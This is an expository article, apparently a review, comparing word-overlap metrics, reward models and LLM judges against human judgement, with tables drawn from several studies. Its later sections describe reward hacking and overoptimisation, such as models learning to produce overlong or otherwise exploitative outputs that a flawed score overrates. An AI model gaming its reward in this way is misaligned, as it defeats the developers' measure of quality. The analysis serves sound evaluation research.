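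The pairs were meant to be hard to judge, so answers written by people had similar numbers of votes or similar marks, and the other answers came from Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two models with similar rankings on Chatbot Arena. Ten annotators who had studied the relevant subjects listed the key points in the reference, looked for them in both answers, and chose the answer that covered them better or declared a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, which took about seven minutes. Three people with doctorates later repeated the task to provide a human baseline.

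This procedure ought to suit ROUGE, because the annotators were also comparing each answer with the reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Scorer | English, all pairs | English, no ties | Chinese, all pairs | Chinese, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3 | – | 76.5 | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 56.6 |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion) | 54.4 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
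| Skywork reward model (27 billion) | 56.0 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| RM-R1 reasoning reward model (14 billion) | 65.7 | 68.0 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| o1-mini as LLM judge | 62.9 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| Length alone | 42.8 | 42.7 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The Skywork models are scalar reward models, which output only a number, while RM-R1 writes out its reasoning before it picks an answer. The reasoning seems to help in English, where RM-R1 leads ROUGE and the Skywork models by about ten points, but RM-R1 has no such lead in Chinese.

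The last row is the strongest evidence against ROUGE and the Skywork models. A rule based on length alone, presumably picking the longer answer, was right on 42.7% of the untied English pairs. Picking the shorter answer would therefore have been right on about 57%, as often as ROUGE or the Skywork models.

### What ties do to the figures

Scalar scores almost never tie. Fan and colleagues rounded scores to three decimal places, so a reward of 2.316 still beat one of 2.314. ROUGE and the Skywork models were therefore almost certain to misjudge any pair that the annotators called a tie. The researchers suggest that this lowered the reward models' results, and in an appendix they repeat the test without the tied pairs.

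Never declaring a tie made little difference, as the "no ties" columns show. If a scorer never declares a tie, its accuracy on all pairs is its accuracy on the untied pairs multiplied by the share of untied pairs. For ROUGE in English that share is 55.5/57.5, or 0.965, so about 4% of the English pairs were ties. The same calculation gives about 8% for Chinese. A scorer that never declared a tie could still have reached 96% in English by judging every untied pair correctly, so ties explain very little of the gap between ROUGE's 56% and the human 83%.

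Ties matter much more for the paper's other measure, macro-F1, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, tie). A scorer that never declares a tie gets zero for that verdict, so its average can't exceed two thirds even if it makes no other mistakes. The smaller Skywork model's macro-F1 of 37.3 in English, compared with 77.7 for people, therefore makes it look worse than it is.

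LLM judges could declare a tie but hardly ever did so correctly. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, recognised 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones.

An evaluator could treat small gaps between a reward model's scores as ties. This works only if equally good answers get similar scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

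Suppose a reward model gives "red" 8, "green" 4 and a wrong answer 3. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but any margin wide enough to make red and green a tie would also make green tie with the wrong answer. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that did badly on long answers scored 81.8 on these questions, so a wider margin might have helped it detect ties, but there were too few tied pairs for it to have gained much.

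### Why the same scores do well on one test and badly on another

In Chang and colleagues' test, Skywork reward models of the same two sizes agreed with Chatbot Arena's users on about 77% of pairs. Here, their agreement with human judgement was about 20 points lower, and agreement for word overlap dropped by nearly as much. Something about these pairs must have made them harder for both methods.

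One likely cause is that the answers were closer in quality. Suppose a score equals a response's true quality plus a random error, with quality measured in standard deviations of that error. The better of two responses then scores higher 84% of the time if they differ in quality by 1.4, but only 58% of the time if they differ by 0.3, even though the scorer is equally noisy in both cases. Two random models on Chatbot Arena often differ a lot, whereas Fan and colleagues looked for answers that were hard to separate.

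That can't be the full explanation, because people still got 83% right. The answers had similar votes or came from similar models, but someone with the reference and seven minutes could usually tell which one covered more of the key points, a difference the scores didn't reflect.

The judges also used different criteria. Users of Chatbot Arena vote for the reply they like, and reward models learn from votes like these. The annotators of long answers had to count key points. In one example, the question is why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. One answer explains that extra fluid helps to move the stone along. The other may be entertaining, but it denies the premise and describes a hospital stay without explaining anything.

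The same example shows the problem with ROUGE. Both answers and the reference mention kidney stones and pain. Fan and colleagues argue that long answers on the same topic share many words with the reference whether or not they contain the point that matters. Their explanation fits the results, but Chang and colleagues also scored long replies, and in their study word overlap was a good guide to human judgement. I suspect nobody would have predicted both outcomes from ROUGE's formula.

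Chatbot Arena's users tend to prefer the longer reply, so any score that favours long texts does somewhat better there because of length alone. On the English long answers, the same preference lowers a score's result. ROUGE's result on Lyu and colleagues' length-balanced pairs fell between its results on those two tests.

The references also matter. Chang and colleagues' best references came from Claude, while the English references for the long answers came from Reddit users. The Chinese answers were on average 1.6 times as long as their references, partly because GPT-4o had turned students' notes into full sentences. For example, "Serious soil erosion" became a sentence that also mentioned the depletion of land resources. ROUGE's F1 lowers an answer's score for such additions, although longer answers seem to have been slightly better in Chinese.

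Finally, Stiennon and colleagues trained and tested their reward models on judgements from the same labellers, whereas the Skywork models were not trained on any judgements by Fan and colleagues' annotators. The largest lead for reward models over word overlap therefore comes from a test in which the same people supplied the training data and the test judgements, and a reward model downloaded for a new task should not be expected to match it.

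### How far people agree with each other

An accuracy of 65% is poor if people agree with each other 95% of the time and excellent if they agree 66% of the time. Fan and colleagues report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was about 0.65. With 4% ties and the other verdicts split evenly, chance agreement is 46%, so they must have agreed on roughly 81% of pairs. Noise in the human verdicts therefore can't explain a score of 56%.

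As the news summaries showed, disagreement between people also limits what any score can achieve. If two people choose the same response with probability a, leaving ties aside, the limit on agreement with one person can be as low as a. It is highest when their disagreement is spread evenly over the pairs:

limit = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The table gives both ends of the range.

| Two people agree (%) | Lowest possible limit (%) | Highest possible limit (%) |
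|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 72 |
| 67 | 67 | 79 |
| 73 | 73 | 84 |
| 81 | 81 | 89 |

The limit is higher when the human verdict is a majority vote, because a majority picks the more popular response more often than one person does. Chatbot Arena records one user's vote per pair, while Lyu and colleagues used the majority of three judges, so percentages from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

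People can also agree with each other less often than language models do. Gehrmann had language models decide whether an article supported the claims in its summary, using 7,793 examples that people had already labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, whereas human raters agree 73% of the time. Since the best accuracy of any prompted model was 73.9%, these two must share many of their mistakes, so asking both adds little.

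### Scores trained for one job

In the same experiment, a metric trained on human labels of this kind had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted model. The metric had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection. But its higher correlation shows that the prompted models hadn't reached the limit set by human disagreement, even though their accuracy was about the same as the agreement between two raters.

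Gehrmann's comparison on translation is weaker evidence than it first appears. CometKiwi, the small metric that beat GPT-4o on translations out of English, was about level with Aya Expanse, a model about 58 times its size, on English into German (68% against 69%). It trailed GPT-4o by 12 points on German into English. Every percentage is a whole number, which suggests about 100 pairs for each direction. With so few pairs, CometKiwi's leads of 6 and 7 points over GPT-4o could be due to chance, though its 18-point deficit on Chinese into English probably isn't. The test does show that a small specialised metric can score in the same range as much larger models on some language pairs.

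The contrast is clearer for writing that must meet set requirements. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses writing requests with five requirements each, covering content, style, format and length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one response to the full request and four more to versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. A good scorer, shown the full request, should rank a response higher the more requirements DeepSeek-R1 was given when writing it. Kendall's tau measures how closely the scorer's ranking matches this order.

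| Scorer | Kendall's tau | Whole ranking correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (8 billion) | 0.754 | 32.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version (8 billion) | 0.825 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as LLM judge | 0.854 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as LLM judge | 0.936 | 78.7 |
| Specialised reward model (7 billion) | 0.946 | 78.0 |
| People | 0.957 | 79.4 |

The general reward models come last, behind an ordinary language model of about the same size. A tau of 0.754 still means that about 88% of pairs are in the right order, but people found this task easy and did comfortably better, so the reward models are missing something about the request.

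The specialised model's success is less surprising because Ren and colleagues trained it on pairs made in the same way as the test responses, by removing requirements. The correct ranking is based on how the researchers made the responses, not on anyone's preferences, so a response that ignores a requested word count could rank low even if readers enjoy it most. The 72-billion-parameter judge, which had no special training, got the whole ranking right slightly more often than the specialised model, although the paper states that the specialised model was best on all three of its measures.

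### Forty-eight metrics on five tasks

Most developers have neither a specialised metric nor thousands of human judgements. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what these developers can do with existing tools. It assembles 48 metrics, of which 29 need a reference (including ROUGE and BLEU) and 19 don't (including several reward models). For each of five tasks, it uses one part of the human ratings to find the best existing metric and another part to test it. The table gives Kendall's tau between metric scores and human ratings.

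| Task | Human feedback | Best existing metric | Qwen3-32B as LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | score from 1 to 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Chat replies | helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Product descriptions | thumbs up or down | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Code suggestions | accepted or rejected | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Travel plans | rating from 1 to 5 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

These figures are low. Without ties, a tau of 0.33 would correspond to 66% pairwise agreement and one of 0.07 to 54%. Existing metrics did best on chat, which reward models are trained on, and worst on travel plans, for which nobody had designed a metric. But the travel data contain only 72 examples, and the judge's figure there is uncertain by about 0.19 either way.

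Ryan and colleagues' own method has a language model invent criteria for the task, adds promising metrics from the collection, and uses regression to fit their weights to the human ratings. Over 25 runs with Qwen3-32B, it selected 125 metrics. Of these, 103 were newly invented criteria, and 20 of the other 22 were reward models.

Only the sentence-simplification data include references, so ROUGE couldn't have been selected on the other four tasks. The result is better evidence that references are often missing than that reward models beat word overlap when both are available.

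The weights in the researchers' sample reports also differ by task. Reward models had the two largest weights for code suggestions and the largest for chat replies. For product descriptions and travel plans, the method used only criteria it had generated itself, such as whether a description urges the reader to buy or whether an itinerary is realistic. A general reward model is unlikely to take into account a shop's need for a call to action.

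On the three tasks where the researchers varied the amount of data, the method reached most of its accuracy with about 80 human ratings, few enough that almost anyone could run a local test. Very small samples are risky. On travel plans, with 37 training examples, the GPT-4o-mini version had a tau of −0.03, slightly worse than guessing.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Developers often choose a reward model by its position on a leaderboard, such as that of RewardBench 2. This benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five areas, each prompt has one acceptable response and three faulty ones, so random guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users.

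RewardBench 2 measures correctness. To avoid imposing subjective preferences, Malik and colleagues count a response as worse if it contains an error or breaks an instruction, not if people like it less. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The highest-scoring model in the paper, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

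To see whether correctness tracks preference, the researchers compared 17 of their own reward models on this benchmark and on votes from Chatbot Arena. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.89, which seems to strongly support using one in place of the other.

Most of that correlation comes from three models that the researchers trained on reversed preferences to make them bad. One of them scored 6.1% on the benchmark and agreed with 36.2% of the votes. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls to 0.46. Without the next-weakest model as well, it falls to 0.14.

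The 14 ordinary models scored between 49.8% and 72.6% on the benchmark, but their agreement with the votes ranged only from 59.5% to 63.5%. So the benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but it is a poor predictor of which of two decent ones will agree more with users.

Reward models that do well on RewardBench 2 can do poorly on other tests. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 leads the Qwen version of the same size by almost six points on RewardBench 2, but it did worse on Ren and colleagues' writing test. The larger Skywork model from the test on long answers scores 75.3% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score about 25%, but it was barely better than a coin toss on the long answers.

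### When people want different things

All the tests described so far assume that one response in each pair is better. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) drops that assumption. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Then they wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. A terse, formal response is best for the first prompt and a chatty one for the second.

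The best scalar reward model, the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the suitable response in 70.0% of pairs and ranked it first among all four responses 49.2% of the time. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, did about as well when asked to rank the responses, with 69.8% and 49.3%, but its rankings were far less stable. Across three phrasings of the same request, the reward model gave the same ranking in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the language model.

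Zhou and Li didn't test overlap scores, but these scores ignore the prompt, so with one reference for the whole task they would rank the four responses identically whatever the user had asked for. They would put the right response first for one prompt in four and get half the pairs right, which is no better than guessing. To do better, they would need a separate reference for each prompt, written in the style the user wanted.

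All the prompts and responses are machine-generated, and each prompt indicates what the user wants, so this tests how well a reward model interprets a request more than how well it handles differences in taste. Real users often don't state their preferences. If 60% of people prefer a short reply to a given prompt and 40% prefer a long one, a reward model that sees only the prompt and the reply can agree with at most 60% of them. More training data wouldn't raise that limit, because the model would need information about who is asking.

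## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

During training, a model writes more and more of whatever scores well, including kinds of text too rare to affect an agreement test. *Overoptimisation* means raising a score so far that quality, as judged by people, stops improving or gets worse.

### How selection finds a score's mistakes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The reward is 0.6 times the response's quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which the third response has a lot of.

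| Response | How often the model writes it | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If the model writes two different responses, the better one gets the higher reward 92% of the time, which would be an excellent result in an agreement test. But best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, picks the bad response whenever it is among the n, and this happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

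| n | Bad response chosen | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

A little selection helps because it mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. With more selection, the chosen response is nearly always a bad one with a high reward. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not see that the responses were getting worse.

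Quality can follow other paths besides rising and then falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The dangerous errors are those that overrate something the model can learn to produce. In the example above, an error that gave the bad response too low a reward would do no harm.

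Real reward models make scoring errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice, and their smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time.

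Exact match has fewer errors of this kind because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. Using a language model as a verifier is riskier because some accept empty answers, and training could teach a model to give them. Even a reliable checker can make a model's output less varied. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), rewarding correct answers tends to have this effect, while penalising wrong ones leaves the model freer to try alternatives.

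### Summaries pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested overoptimisation with human judges. They trained several models to raise the score from an early version of their reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

Here π and π_start are the probabilities that the model being trained and the starting model assign to summary y. The logarithm, averaged over summaries from the model being trained, is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far that model has moved from the starting model. A smaller β lets it move further.

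Labellers compared each model's summaries with the references. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. (The models whose summaries people preferred to the references came from a later reward model.)

The researchers then compared ROUGE with three reward models by using each to choose the best of n summaries, with n up to 2,048. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level, then fell faster. Mediocre reference summaries would explain this, and would also explain why ROUGE's agreement with human judgments dropped to chance. People preferred summaries from the models trained on human feedback, although those models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained only by imitation.

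Best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 6.6 for n = 2,048, while one of the heavily trained models reached 250. But labellers found the results of best-of-n and training about equally good at the same average reward, so a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself.

Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they measured quality with a stronger "gold" reward model. Their curves therefore show two reward models increasingly disagreeing, which is weaker evidence than human votes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the problem, but helped less each time.

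### Training on BLEU

After the ROUGE result, BLEU looks like a poor choice of training target, but Chang and colleagues got good results with it. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written about 45% of the references in the larger set, and language models the rest. The training method, GRPO, draws eight responses to a prompt and makes those with a positive advantage more likely:

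advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The researchers trained from the same starting point with two different rewards, BLEU and the smaller Skywork reward model, making one pass over the prompts with each. They also trained models to imitate the references and, as a check, trained models with a random number as the reward. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

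| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Random reward | Skywork reward | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 34.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 30.1 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 29.1 | 33.2 | – | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU gave about nine tenths of the improvement that training with the reward model gave. The gap comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, and the two were within a point of each other on the other three benchmarks. For the smaller Qwen model, BLEU gave about six tenths of the improvement. BLEU beat the reward model on Llama, but imitation beat both. The random reward barely helped one Qwen model and harmed the other, so the gains from BLEU come from its scores.

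Two of the paper's authors, who hadn't seen any outputs before, also compared 120 pairs of responses from two versions of the larger Qwen model. One judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, and ties were common, since both judges named a winner in only 63 pairs. Two equally good models that tied on 30% of pairs would each get 65%. The result makes it unlikely that the BLEU-trained version is much worse, but it's too imprecise to show that the two methods are equal.

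The BLEU-trained model scored higher on factual accuracy than the reward-trained one on two of three sets of questions and about the same on the third. VeriScore, the automatic method used to measure accuracy, checks the claims in a response but not whether they answer the question.

As a side effect, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!" after BLEU training and 70.6% with "Sure!" after reward model training. Fewer than 1% of the references contain "Certainly!", so BLEU is unlikely to have rewarded it directly. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a habit the model already had.

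### Why BLEU held up when ROUGE didn't

The two studies differ in how far they optimized, as well as in their choice of overlap score. Chang and colleagues trained only briefly and report the end result of each run, so their study can't show whether further training would have lowered quality. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately kept optimizing past the point where quality peaked.

The models also had different starting points. The summary model had already learned to imitate references, whereas the Qwen models had no official training as assistants. Much of what they needed to learn, such as following instructions and laying out an answer, would bring their responses closer to almost any decent reference. The references were probably also better than what these small models could write, so the models could improve by copying them.

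Better references may help, but there is little evidence from training. Chang and colleagues compared references written by different models. They report a correlation of 0.34 between how well BLEU agreed with people when using a model's references and how good the model trained on those references was. They call this moderately strong, but it is based on only a handful of reference writers and could easily be chance. Models trained on the best references, which Claude and o4-mini wrote, did match the one trained with the reward model.

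In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, training Qwen models on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, lowered GPT-4's average rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5, and of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.21 to 2.62. The models had already been through their official assistant training, and many of the references were Reddit answers or outputs of an old OpenAI model. This fits the idea that an overlap score helps only while the model has something to learn from the references.

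### A reward model that paid for length

The same study compares four rewards: ROUGE-L, the semantic metric BERTScore, the 3-billion-parameter general reward model GRM, and PrefBERT. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 ratings to score a response against a reference. The nearly 30,000 training prompts call for explanations and other long answers.

Four of the authors then rated responses to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table gives ratings out of 5 for the larger of the two Qwen models. It has two columns for the human ratings because the published overall figures don't match the results for the three groups of 50 prompts. For instance, PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating in any of the groups.

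| Training reward | GPT-4 | People, published overall | People, average of three groups | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 180 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |

GRM shows overoptimisation most clearly. By step 60 of training, the model's responses were already reaching the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 rated it highest of the five models, but people rated it lowest, mainly because its responses were too long.

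Training with PrefBERT gets the highest human ratings in both sets of figures, but its lead over ROUGE-L is 0.05 in one and 0.35 in the other. Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made little difference to the human ratings. The paper suggests that these scores changed too little during training to give a strong signal. This is doubtful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Four responses with ROUGE-L scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. It seems more likely that small differences in ROUGE-L often had nothing to do with quality, and GRPO enlarged them anyway.

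### Nine reward models and one language model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They drew 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the response it scored highest became the preferred response, and one at a randomly chosen lower rank became the rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models and some models without this training, not knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

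The table includes two measures of the reward models themselves, both from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web summary of the study by Frick, Li and colleagues. One is how often a reward model agreed with users about which of two responses to a hard prompt was better. The other is how closely its ranking of 20 chatbots on those prompts correlated with the users' ranking.

| Reward model | Pairwise agreement (%) | Correlation of chatbot rankings | Arena score after training |
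|---|---|---|---|
| Athene (70 billion) | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene (8 billion) | 64.6 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 (7 billion) | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias (8 billion) | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork (8 billion) | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork (27 billion) | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 (20 billion) | 61.0 | 0.76 | 1173 |
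| Nemotron (340 billion) | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine trained models scored below the untrained one. The differences are only 2 to 6 points and each score is uncertain by about 10, so these reward models probably did no harm, but they didn't help either. The model trained with the larger Athene reward model scored highest, closing about three quarters of the gap to Llama 3.1 70B. Frick and several colleagues had also helped to develop Athene, though the voters couldn't have known which model was trained with it.

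Pairwise agreement predicted the training results in this table fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Agreement with people's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of about zero with those results. The larger Skywork model ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did, but it had the lowest pairwise agreement, and training with it didn't help. This is expected if training depends on how a score ranks single responses.

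Frick and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.80 with the outcome of training when they judged each reward model mostly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any category. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the outcome. These correlations are rough because they come from nine reward models.

DPO is also a mild test, because each reward model scored only responses the model wrote before training. A method that keeps scoring new responses as the model changes gives the model more chances to find responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Malik and colleagues found that some reward models did well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-n but lagged in this kind of training. These reward models were built from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used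 in training. Six better-matched reward models had RewardBench 2 scores from 59.9 to 68.7, but training with them led to almost identical results, between 59.5 and 60.4.

### Grading with an independent score

A model trained to raise a score will usually do well on that score, whether or not it has improved. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a speech model on several overlap scores in turn. Training on each score gave the best result on that score, usually at the expense of the others. Evaluators should therefore not grade a model with the reward model that trained it or selected its responses.

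Cui and colleagues tested best-of-n by having UltraRM pick among responses from the chat model UltraLM. They used a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval, to measure how often the chosen response beat one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose from 76.53% with one response to 84.64% with the best of two and 91.54% with the best of 16. More than half of the gain came from the second response. The test stopped at 16, so it doesn't show where overoptimisation would begin.

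This separation is incomplete, because AlpacaEval's judge was GPT-4, which had also written many of UltraRM's training labels. Any preferences that UltraRM learned from GPT-4 would count as quality on AlpacaEval. People didn't judge the best-of-16 responses, but they did judge up to 100 AlpacaEval pairs involving the version of UltraLM that Cui and colleagues trained with UltraRM. Its win rate was 78.5% according to people and 83.9% according to GPT-4. A bias of about 5 points wouldn't explain a 15-point gain, so most of the improvement from best-of-16 is probably real.

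A judge model from another company doesn't necessarily match human judgments more closely. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the same model's win rate was 95.1%. Claude's average across all three benchmarks, 76.1%, was also further from the human average than GPT-4's was.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in translation. They had a language model write 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to pick the one most similar to the others. The table shows results for English into Chinese. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics.

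| Metric used to pick | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 44.34 |

The translations picked with each neural metric scored highest on that metric. Picking by BLEU didn't raise BLEU scores, probably because the method compares the translations with each other and not with the reference.

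COMET and BLEURT disagree here, but on the other three language pairs each also gave good scores to the other's picks. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two metrics have similar training data and can make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that, on individual translations, picking with one metric also inflated the other's scores. COMET's scores were inflated relative to human ratings as well. LLM judges had the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 picked the Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell.

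The effect was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. The translations then improved on most metrics, though each metric still tended to give higher scores to the system trained on data selected with it.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses several other metrics to predict the score the affected metric would have given. The prediction is based on translations that no metric had picked. The correction ranked translations and systems more accurately than existing metrics for most language pairs.

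*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a simpler safeguard: it picks translations with one metric, CometKiwi, and grades them with five others, including BLEU. One of those five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, so its scores are weaker evidence of quality. The researchers also had people rate the English-to-Japanese translations, the only part of the check that doesn't depend on an automatic score.
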